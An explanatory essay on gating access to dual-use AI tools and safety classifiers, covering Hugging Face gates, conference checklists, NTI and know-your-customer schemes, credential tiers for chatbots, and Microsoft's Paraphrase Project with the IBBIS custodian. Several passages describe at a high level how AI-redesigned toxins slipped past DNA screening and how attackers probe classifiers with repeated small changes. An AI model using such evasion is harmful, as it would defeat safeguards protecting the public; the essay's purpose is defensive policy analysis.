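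Several people had a similar experience with SAM 3.1, a Meta model that picks out objects in images. A developer in China, liangzi001, wrote in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access* that Meta had refused access "without a stated reason". A robotics researcher at Harbin Institute of Technology, hallowheart, asked in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* whether Meta needed more information. Another user, zrcml123, wrote in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application* that they had not knowingly completed an application. Export rules might explain some of these refusals, but the applicants had no way to tell.

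Decisions can be inconsistent too. A user who posted *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* had got the model from Meta's site but was refused access on Hugging Face. Posts like these can't show how common such problems are, since people who are given access rarely write about it, and a malicious applicant would also send a polite appeal. But they suggest that some of the 998 in the example would be real people with ordinary projects.

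Approval times are harder to establish. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users of a Llama model to expect an answer within one working day. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had been waiting "a while" for access to several Llama models, and another user suggested finding an ungated copy. Slow approval can therefore lead honest users to bypass the gate.

Gates also make research harder to repeat. Under automatic approval this is mostly a nuisance. A script that fetches the model fails until each person who runs it has opened an account, accepted the conditions and set up a token. Fine-grained tokens also need a separate permission for gated models, according to a reply to *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*. Manual review is a more serious obstacle, because another team can repeat an experiment only if the developer grants it access. The developer might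 stop reading applications when the project ends, withdraw access halfway through an experiment, or refuse access, including to teams that doubt its results.

### How conferences encourage gates

Another reason for researchers to add a gate is that conferences ask about it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. Question 11 asks about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. According to the guidelines, authors should release such models in a way that allows "controlled use", for example by requiring users to agree to usage guidelines or by restricting access. Question 10, on the wider effects of the research, lists "gated release of models" as a possible way to reduce harm. That phrase was already in the NeurIPS (2022) checklist, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-technology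 conferences, also uses it.

The checklist puts only mild pressure on authors. They may answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a "no" is not normally grounds for rejection. Many papers have nothing to guard. Chagas, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) answered "not applicable" for *Inference-Time Decision Calibration for Temporal Classification* because they were releasing only code, settings and results from well-known datasets. But reviewers take the answers into account, and "yes" looks better than "no". The easiest way for a team with a deadline to answer "yes" is to turn on access requests with automatic approval, which takes a few minutes. A click-through promise like WildGuard's fits the example in the guidelines, and authors are asked to describe their safeguards but not to give evidence that they work. The checklist therefore probably encourages weak gates more than strong ones.

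Other NeurIPS rules favour openness. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers should control the use of risky models, but should also make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine them. For datasets, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers they should be able to get the data without a personal request to the lead researcher. It accepts gates only in rare cases, where ethics or the public interest requires one and there is an established, efficient process for granting access. One practical reason for such a rule is reviewer anonymity, since applying through Hugging Face gives the authors the reviewer's username and email address.

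A procedure like Maastricht's, which requires a signed contract and a committee's approval, might not count as efficient when the review period is about four weeks. But the same guidelines also warn against too little control. Their example of a paper that may need an ethics review is one whose dataset, meant for testing child-safety classifiers, doesn't seem to have an appropriate gate.

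## Who should be allowed in

Reviewers of applications need a rule for deciding them. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) looked for one for detectors of AI-generated video, which raise much the same problem as safety classifiers. Wider access to a detector makes it easier for someone to learn how to fool it, but journalists and fact-checkers need detectors as much as large platforms do. After consulting ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work, they concluded there was no best approach.

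### Five grounds for admission

A reviewer can consider an applicant's identity, institution, stated purpose, ability to keep the material safe, and ability to act on what the tool finds. These criteria predict different things, and each excludes some honest applicants.

Checking applicants' identities lets the developer refuse people under sanctions and trace anyone who breaks the rules. A confirmed identity is weak evidence of good intent, though, since most people who might misuse a classifier have no record of doing so. Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), an interviewee warns that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.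 The danger would be greater for a group that documents its own government's abuses.

Institutional affiliation is better evidence of an applicant's legitimacy in biology than in content moderation. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that most AI tools for biological design have little practical effect until someone tests the results in a laboratory, which usually takes an employer or a formal collaborator. Nobody needs a laboratory to sort harmful images or practise evading a classifier. Many honest users of classifiers also work outside any institution a reviewer would recognise. In the earlier example, 10,000 people applied for a classifier and 20 of them meant harm. If three in ten of the honest applicants had no institution, a rule requiring affiliation would refuse 2,994 of them. Even if the rule also stopped all 20 malicious applicants, it would refuse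 about 150 honest applicants for each malicious one.

Applicants can invent a purpose, so a stated purpose is of little use when they apply. It becomes more useful later, when the developer can compare it with what they do. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that issues a signed approval for one complete biological design plan, which doesn't work for any other plan. This kind of check only works if users have to go through the developer's software every time. Asking for a purpose also disadvantages people who want to explore a tool before settling on a project.

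An honest applicant can still lose the material. UK Biobank, which holds health data on British volunteers, has a committee that checks whether applicants are "bona fide researchers". In April 2026, its participants' data, with names and other identifiers removed, was reportedly listed on commercial websites overseas. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that oversight has to continue after admission. Checking an applicant's security directly addresses the risk of losing the material, though it favours organisations with their own IT staff. With hosted access, the applicant has only a password to protect, but passwords get stolen too. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a spy agency using a newspaper reporter's login to test whether a detector will catch its fake videos.

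Whether an applicant can act on a classifier's results is a better guide to the benefit of giving them access than to the risk of misuse. A platform can take an image down and a hotline can pass it to the police, while a curious individual can do little with the label. A developer can also write this criterion into its terms, for instance by requiring users to report any illegal images the classifier finds. But applied strictly, it would exclude auditors, who want to find the classifier's mistakes rather than act on its results.

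### NTI's framework for biological AI

The most detailed admission rules so far come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Carter and Butchello wrote them for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as the shape of a protein. They interviewed people behind six existing or planned access schemes, then 15 other experts, and discussed a draft at a workshop in September 2025. Nobody has yet measured whether the proposed rules prevent misuse.

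*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models need outside controls more than chatbots do, because they can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Most safety classifiers have similar limits and label whatever anyone sends them.

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels according to how far someone could misuse them to cause biological harm:

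- Level 1 (very low): a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules
- Level 2 (low): a general model trained on a wide range of proteins or genomes, whose results nobody has tested in a laboratory
- Level 3 (medium): a model that redesigns one harmless virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity, and that probably wouldn't work for other viruses
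- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments on what different variants do

To assign a tool to a level, its developer compares it with a list of misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, which Carter and Butchello adapted from work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Three features can move a tool up a level: training on new experimental data instead of public data, producing designs unlike anything known in nature, and working across many organisms. Ideally biosecurity experts would do a full assessment, but many developers can't get one.

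The risk level and the type of access together determine whom the developer should admit.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

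Hosting a tool therefore lowers the requirement by one step. Carter and Butchello justify this on the grounds that a host can monitor use, keep the tool's safeguards in place and follow up anything odd. Hosting also helps users who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves.

The criteria for legitimacy build on each other. An "identifiable, legitimate" user passes an automated check of an email address or phone number and shows a link to a relevant institution or group through an institutional email address, membership of the group or a reasonable explanation. If the reviewer doesn't know the institution, they look for its website. To confirm a reason for access, the reviewer also speaks to the applicant by phone or video or checks a government identity document, then looks for evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference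 talks. For a specific project, the reviewer examines grant papers or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello took this approach from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies often go further than NTI's highest level by asking for a signature from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

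Money is a likely obstacle. Many interviewees thought the registration needed at level 2 would be little trouble for users, but a laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain it for years. Levels 3 and 4 need extra staff and continuing support. One small foundation that shares biological datasets had avoided the problem by dealing mostly with people it already knew, which is cheap but does not help applicants it doesn't know.

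### What carries over to safety classifiers

The basic design suits classifiers well. A developer can match the strictness of the check to the danger of the tool, and can usually require less of people who don't need the weights. Comparing a real gate with the framework can also reveal inconsistencies. AI2 calls its WildGuard classifier "low risk" and approves everyone who completes the form. That gate is unnecessary if "low risk" means NTI's level 1, but too weak if it means level 2, because nobody confirms that the applicant has any affiliation.

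The risk levels don't carry over to classifiers, since the misuse scenarios all concern toxins, pathogens and biological weapons. A classifier's developer would need a list of scenarios covering evasion, reversal, sorting and censorship. Two of the three warning features have rough equivalents for classifiers. Scarce expert training data makes a classifier harder to replace and more worrying to reverse, and a classifier that accepts any written policy is more useful to a censor than one trained on a single policy. The third feature, novel designs, matters only when someone can use the classifier to guide a design program, as the drug company did with its toxicity predictor.

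The evidence of legitimacy also needs to change, because a moderator at a small forum has no publications or grant. A reviewer could instead check that the forum exists, read its rules and call a number published on its site.

Hosting also protects less against misuse of a classifier than of a biological design tool, because sorting and censorship need only the labels. Hosted access can also help with evasion. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker who keeps making tiny changes to a fake video will get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate after an average of 1,000 attempts. This assumes each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, which favours the attacker, but it shows why lowering the requirement by a full step makes sense only if the host limits the number of requests.

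The last difference is that suspicious requests are harder to recognise for a classifier than for a biological tool. The host of a biological tool can raise a flag when someone asks for a design related to a dangerous pathogen. But honest moderators routinely submit threats and abuse to a classifier, so its host can't judge senders by the harmful content in their requests.

### The "know your customer" proposal

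Feldman and colleagues want the hosts of biological AI tools to verify who their users are and watch for suspicious activity, as banks must do with their customers. They reason that no current method can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, but a host can at least know who asked for it. Their scheme has three layers: identity checks, output screening and monitoring.

Researchers apply through their own institution, which confirms who they are, takes responsibility for them and assesses their plans. The host decides which institutions it trusts and can require more for a riskier model, such as proof that the institution has a biosafety committee. The host also refuses anyone on government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist groups or restricted companies, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

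The host then screens each output against known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match prompts questions but doesn't automatically block the user. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher developing an influenza vaccine who generates something resembling a viral protein. A reviewer would see that this fits the declared purpose and let the work continue. If the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the same output would lead to a closer review.

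Monitoring looks for patterns over a longer period, such as repeated flags or unexpected changes in use. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone. Hosts would also share a list of the users and institutions they had removed, so that a banned user couldn't move to a competitor.

Output screening and monitoring run on the host's computers, so both fail as soon as someone downloads the weights. The identity check has at least taken place by then, and an employer can still discipline its staff. But the scheme's main penalty is loss of access, which hardly affects someone with a private copy. Feldman and colleagues accept this and conclude that developers must not release the tools openly. They also acknowledge that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that a genuine employee could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They expect the scheme to work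 best against lone actors.

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a precedent for relying on institutions. The government sets the rules and carries out security checks, while each laboratory manages access day to day. The program shows that this division of work is practical, but a file is much easier to copy than a vial in a locked freezer.

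Screening a safety classifier's output reveals almost nothing, since the output is a label or a number. Monitoring requests is more promising, provided the host watches patterns and not content. A moderator's requests should rise and fall with activity on the site they moderate. Someone practising evasion might send hundreds of near-identical versions of one item and stop when the label changes to "safe". A censor would be harder to spot, because their requests look much like a moderator's.

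### Matching credentials to outputs

A developer can also give someone access to only part of a tool. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that chatbot developers divide sensitive answers into categories and require a different credential for each. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, instructions for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

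While the chatbot is writing its answer, a classifier assigns the answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and name the credential needed. In borderline cases it can let the chatbot finish, log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it. The scheme is partly a defence against attackers who break a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. It also helps honest specialists, whom a chatbot would otherwise refuse because it can't tell them from other users.

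The proposal is most convincing for questions that a chatbot already refuses, because users who prove their identity can get more answers and those who decline are no worse off. Wybitul expects only a small burden from requiring credentials for questions that chatbots now answer without them. Existing services can check an identity for less than $2 per user. Even if every question related to pathogens required verification, he estimates that only 0.85% of questions to a chatbot would be affected. For comparison, he cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of questions.

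The burden would fall unevenly around that average. Most people would never notice the check, while a virologist might meet it on almost every question. Anyone who evades the classifier that sorts the answers would also avoid the credential check. To prevent this, Wybitul suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate module of the chatbot, so that an attacker who kept the module from switching on would lose the knowledge too, but this remains theoretical. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing what biology chatbots refuse to discuss, similarly recommends giving verified scientists more access, but notes that nobody has systematically introduced such user checks in AI biosecurity.

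The same idea could work for a hosted safety classifier. Everyone might get a plain "safe" or "unsafe", and verified users might also get the exact score. Moderators can use the score to set a threshold, but attackers can use it to check whether their latest change has brought them closer to that threshold. Like output screening, this restriction works only while the developer runs the model.

### The fairness objection

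Reviewers tend to trust credentials that rich institutions issue. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards established, well-resourced organisations over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Wybitul recognises that some certificates don't exist in every country. An independent researcher may have excellent skills but no institutional email address, and a small platform may have only one volunteer moderator.

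Feldman and colleagues are less troubled by this. They see little reason for unaffiliated people, who aren't doing advanced research, to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. That is reasonable for a few very dangerous models, but it would be a poor rule for safety classifiers because small platforms are among the users these tools are supposed to help.

Gates also put a burden on small developers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees have only recently begun to value open software and mostly wouldn't give credit for a gated release. Since it would also have to pay to host the model for years, a university laboratory has little reason to run a careful gate.

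One reply is to publish the criteria, so that applicants know what to send and can challenge a decision that breaks the rules. People disagree about how precise the rules should be. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for objective rules that leave little room for local judgement, so that similar cases get similar answers. Several of NTI's interviewees wanted flexibility for applicants in unusual circumstances, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, faces both demands over the AI platform it is building. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen) promises clear criteria set in advance, while participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked for decisions about trusted users to take account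 of context. A sensible compromise is to fix what an applicant must prove but accept several kinds of proof, such as an affiliation, a public record of past work or a reference from a known organisation.

Sponsorship is another reply. Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution could vouch for an independent researcher if it takes responsibility for supervising them. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest that civil society organisations could vet journalists and others in their networks, with funding and training provided alongside access. Both arrangements would punish a sponsor for admitting the wrong person. A sponsor that gains nothing from admitting the right one will probably be too cautious, so Leibowicz and colleagues also want these organisations to have a reason to share access widely. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a useful sign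 of risk. This seems unfair to outsiders, since an institution may refuse because it has never met the person or has no time to supervise them.

Appeals are especially important if hosts share lists of banned users, because a single mistake could shut someone out of the whole field. Yet Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each host. Bloomfield and colleagues are stricter, and want guaranteed decision times and an appeal to a neutral body. They cite problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees decide who may use human genetic data. The committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Wybitul would add temporary manual approval for people who can't obtain a certificate where they live.

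These remedies all cost money, which a developer offering a free classifier may not want to spend. A cheaper option is to make each access decision matter less. Leibowicz and colleagues would give wide access to weaker detectors and refer particularly harmful items to people with stronger ones. A local reporter with one suspicious video can then get an answer about it without anyone having to decide whether the reporter should have the weights.

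### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Admission rules are hardest to apply in an emergency, when many people need access at once. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, have proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels that would control new data about pathogens before developers can train AI models on it. There is some evidence that this would work, because two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, were trained without data on certain viruses and did much worse on tasks involving them.

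| Level | Kind of data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None needed |
| BDL-1 | General genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
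| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system and receive only results that had passed a check. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's originators, guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay open.

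*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. Early studies of how mutations in the coronavirus affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but an expert panel would first have to decide that the outbreak was serious. Researchers shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine companies were choosing designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The panel would have had to judge an unfamiliar virus within days, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had met.

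The controls might not have delayed the genome itself for long, since a plain sequence belongs in BDL-1, where Pannu expects users to need little more than an account. Pannu also recalls that designing the vaccines took very little time. Clinical trials, approval and distribution took far longer, so a short delay in getting data to the designers might have changed little. However, the designers could work fast because earlier research on the related SARS virus had shown them which protein to target. If similar research were under BDL-3 in the next pandemic, a company without approval could lose time at the start. The controls would probably have slowed laboratory studies of the new virus more than the vaccines, and the length of the delay would have depended on who already had permission in January.

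Approving people before an emergency is probably better than making exceptions during one, and this applies to safety classifiers too. When a video of an attack is spreading, a small platform needs help within hours, and a reviewer has no time to check its security. A developer could approve platforms in advance, give those that apply during an emergency a temporary hosted account, and do the full check later. Attackers can fake urgency to get an account, but the developer can close it the next day. An emergency is a poor reason to release weights, because the developer can't recall them.

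### The least access that meets the need

Most applicants can do what they need without the weights. The table below applies to a classifier sensitive enough to justify a gate. When a comparable classifier is openly available, the burden of checks like these would outweigh the harm they prevent.

| Applicant | Least access that meets the need | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public or reporter with an occasional suspicious item | A few hosted requests a day, or an expert who tests the item for them | A working email address |
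| Small platform moderating its own posts | Hosted access, with a limit based on the site's traffic | That the site exists and the applicant runs it |
| Platform, hospital or bank that can't send data outside | Weights on its own secured machines | The organisation, its security and a named person in charge |
| Academic or independent researcher measuring errors | Hosted access with a higher limit, until the project ends | The project, plus an affiliation, past work or a sponsor |
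| Researcher who needs to retrain the classifier or study how it works | Weights inside a secure research system, with checks on what leaves it | The project, the researcher's identity and someone who can confirm both |
| Peer reviewer repeating an experiment | A temporary hosted account arranged through the conference, so the reviewer stays anonymous | Confirmation from the conference |
| Hotline or police unit with material it can't share | Weights on a machine with no internet connection | Legal authority to hold the material, security and ability to act on the results |
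| Unapproved platform in an emergency | A temporary hosted account with a strict limit | A call to the platform's published number, with the other checks afterwards |

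## Tiered release through an independent custodian

A developer can leave these access decisions to a custodian, an independent body that holds the restricted material. Microsoft did this with the data and code from its Paraphrase Project. The project studied a kind of safety classifier, the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Its results could help people repair that software or defeat it.

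### The weakness and the repair

DNA manufacturers can use screening software to stop a harmful biological design before anyone makes it. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software would no longer flag it. Four manufacturers screened the redesigned versions, and virtually all the versions passed. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, reports in *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that a US government biosecurity official who saw a paper on the work at the workshop told Horvitz he probably shouldn't distribute it.

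The team followed a practice from computer security, where researchers usually keep a flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) describes ten months of confidential work with manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The team extended the test from one toxin to 72 proteins and, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, more than 75,000 redesigned variants. In about July 2024, it informed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, of the weakness and told them where to get the repaired software.

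The repaired software still missed a small fraction of the potentially hazardous variants. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four repaired tools on a related problem. Two did well without further changes and the other two improved after an upgrade, but the study still called for new kinds of screening because AI design tools keep getting better.

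### Deciding what to publish

In a podcast that Microsoft released with the study, Wittmann recalled that manufacturers patched the original flaw within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how.

Experts gave the team contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were too serious to share anything. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, a co-author, described the review of an early report at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Under that procedure, objections to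 different parts of a report could add up to removing all of it, even if each reviewer objected to only a small part.

The journal's reviewers wanted more detail. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gives a milder account in the podcast, saying that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. The authors couldn't satisfy both the reviewers and those who wanted less disclosed if every reader had to receive the same information. They proposed that a committee decide on requests for the sensitive parts, and took the idea to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025.

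The public paper also became more informative. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said in the podcast that it restored a lot of information missing from the version the team posted in December 2024. For each kind of data, the team asked what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. Applying the marginal-gain test to parts of the study in this way let them publish more than if they had treated all of it as equally dangerous.

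### How the IBBIS scheme works

Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material, from least to most hazardous:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software flagged
- the code for the whole process

She described the danger cautiously, saying that the sequences might help someone a little if they would otherwise have to set up the tools themselves, and that having the screening results as well might help them considerably. Horvitz describes the tiers a little differently, starting with low-risk summaries, but he also puts the software at the top. The second tier is the most clearly dual-use part of the study, since knowing what a screening tool misses would help both someone repairing it and someone trying to get past it.

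Researchers apply to IBBIS and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews the request. Alexanian said most people should be able to get access, and that the scheme focuses on defining what would disqualify someone. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and a link to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation of why they don't have one. Carter and Butchello ask roughly the same of people who want the full version of a medium-risk biological tool.

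IBBIS sends refused applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree. This is much better than the unexplained refusals some Hugging Face users receive. However, the reply goes back to IBBIS, and neither Horvitz nor Alexanian mentions an appeal to anyone else.

Approved researchers sign a usage agreement before they receive anything. IBBIS tailors the agreement to each case and includes non-disclosure terms, which work much like a no-redistribution clause in a model's licence.

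The scheme also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, although Horvitz doesn't explain how anyone would decide that it has. The tiers could reach that point at different times. Once every screening tool in use catches all the variants, a record of what the old versions missed is mostly of historical interest. The code might remain sensitive for longer, because people could use it to make new variants.

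If IBBIS can no longer store and distribute the material, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this work in perpetuity, modelled on the funding of a Stanford study of AI, which lasts as long as the university exists. Horvitz doesn't give the amount. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, $2.5 million would produce $100,000 a year, which might cover one member of staff and some secure storage.

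### What the custodian adds

A custodian has less reason than a study's authors to refuse access to the authors' rivals and critics, but IBBIS is only partly independent here. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists IBBIS's Alexanian among the study's contributors, and Microsoft pays for the scheme through an endowment. When a critic applies, the endowment is probably a smaller concern than the co-authorship, since a donor who has already paid has less influence than one who renews a grant each year. IBBIS could keep the study's authors out of decisions about who may check their work, but Horvitz doesn't say who sits on the committee.

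The custodian also has more relevant experience than most authors. Few research groups have had to judge whether a stranger's project is plausible, whereas IBBIS specialises in biosecurity and based its process on the customer checks that DNA manufacturers already carry out. IBBIS should also keep answering requests after the original research project ends, which authors may not do.

The arrangement let *Science* publish a study without all of its methods, because a sceptical researcher still had a way to get them. Horvitz believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information before. If the committee refused nearly everyone, however, readers would have to take the results on trust, just as they would if the authors had kept the data.

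The scheme is well designed, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these is happening. Horvitz and Alexanian both described it in October 2025, when it was new and Alexanian still called it a pilot. More than a year later, there seem to be no published figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee has approved, or how long they waited, and no public record of anyone using the restricted material to reproduce the study.

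### Cost, delay and the risk of leaks

Few developers could pay for an arrangement like this alone, and Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that government funders would need to help. Sharing a custodian would spread the expense. Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to other groups about a similar process for their data, and a second dataset should cost less than the first because the committee and the forms already exist.

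Decisions may also be slow. Horvitz and Alexanian don't mention a deadline for the committee. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for people who want to use restricted terms or sequences with its biology models, states that review may take up to 30 days. A historian of the project could wait that long, but the delay would be too long for someone repairing a flaw that attackers already know about. The Paraphrase team avoided the problem by giving manufacturers the repair directly, more than a year before the paper came out, so the custodian mainly serves researchers who arrive later. Even they may find that the material is soon out of date. Diggans said that the AI tools in the study were two years old by the time of publication, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

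Relying on one custodian creates a single point of failure. A break-in at IBBIS could expose all three tiers at once. An overcautious committee could deny access to the whole field, and the pattern Diggans saw among the early reviewers could easily recur there. The succession plan helps only if IBBIS closes. A second custodian would let refused applicants apply elsewhere, but it would also create another target for theft.

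The custodian has much less control over the material once it sends it out. A non-disclosure agreement gives honest recipients a reason to be careful, but it can't prevent copying. If each researcher admitted to check a study has an independent 1% chance of losing the material or passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 researchers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. Tiers reduce the damage because someone who needs only the sequences never receives the code. IBBIS could reduce it further by keeping the code on its own computers and letting researchers run it there, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for the most dangerous pathogen data.

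An attacker might also recreate withheld material without a leak. Microsoft's team built its process from open-source tools, so withholding the code mostly increases the time and effort an attacker needs, and AI may be reducing both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of whether AI coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI warns that if they can, withholding a tool may no longer prevent its misuse. The screening results should be harder to recreate than the code, because they come from tests on the manufacturers' own software. In the long run, a custodian may therefore be more useful for holding test results than programs.

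A custodian that works through a journal can reach only people who want to publish in one. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publications and just post their models online. He favours openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs, and thinks researchers should consider the risks well before publication.

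### RAND's criteria for hazardous findings

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and is part of RAND, an American research organisation. The procedure starts before the research does. It is a way to judge whether material is hazardous and what to do about it, whereas a custodian decides who may see hazardous material.

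Researchers submit a short form with their project proposal, describing what dangerous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and what benefits would be lost if the information stayed private. If there is no hazard, they can skip most of the questions. They complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner, and repeat both forms at the end in case the work has produced something unexpected. The short form usually takes less than half an hour and the longer one about an hour.

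The second form includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how serious the consequences would be. RAND's managers use the average scores to place the project on a five-by-five grid, which assigns it to one of four risk groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as the methods or sensitive data |
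| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Don't do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. The managers also read the written answers, because the grid can mislead. Atanda and colleagues warn that it works worst for unlikely disasters, since a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score. If the disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100,000 at a 0.01% chance and $10 million at a 1% chance.

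The recommendation for intermediate risks is close to what Microsoft's team first tried, which the reviewers at *Science* objected to. The recommendation for high risks would have kept the findings from the public. The IBBIS scheme falls between the two, making the findings public and restricting the details. RAND's list has no such option, but Atanda and colleagues describe the list as a starting point, and a custodian would be a sensible addition. One of their expert advisers said that information is very difficult to control once someone has given it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis. A custodian would at least keep a record of who received it and on what terms.

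RAND's procedure is less independent than the IBBIS scheme. In difficult cases its managers can call in a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises, and the centre makes the final decision. The centre therefore has a conflict of interest, because it may want to publish its work or avoid embarrassment.

The procedure's main advantage is that it comes early. If Microsoft's team had agreed at the outset on what would be too hazardous to publish, it might have spent less time on the question later. The scores wouldn't have ended the disagreement, though. Diggans told the workshop that experts' views on such risks are essentially opinions, because nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they are good weapons. A grid may do no more than put those opinions in a form that others can compare and challenge.

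Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions consider publishing combined statistics on their reviews. IBBIS could publish the number of requests, the common reasons for refusal and the typical wait without revealing anything dangerous. Readers could use these figures to judge whether they can rely on the journal's assurance.

### Custodians for other safety classifiers

The Paraphrase Project had an unusual advantage because its defenders were few and easy to find. The team could reach much of the industry through one consortium and repair the software before telling anyone else. A flaw in a widely used chatbot classifier would affect thousands of platforms, too many for a developer to warn quietly.

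Separating a classifier from its test results carries over more easily. An auditor could publish a classifier's recall and false positive rate, and leave the list of harmful items it missed with a custodian. Platforms could then compare products without giving attackers working examples. This would suit classifiers for child abuse images particularly well, since outsiders have so few figures on how they perform. The custodian would need legal authority to hold the images, so an established hotline would be a better choice than a new organisation. An ordinary insult filter wouldn't justify a committee.

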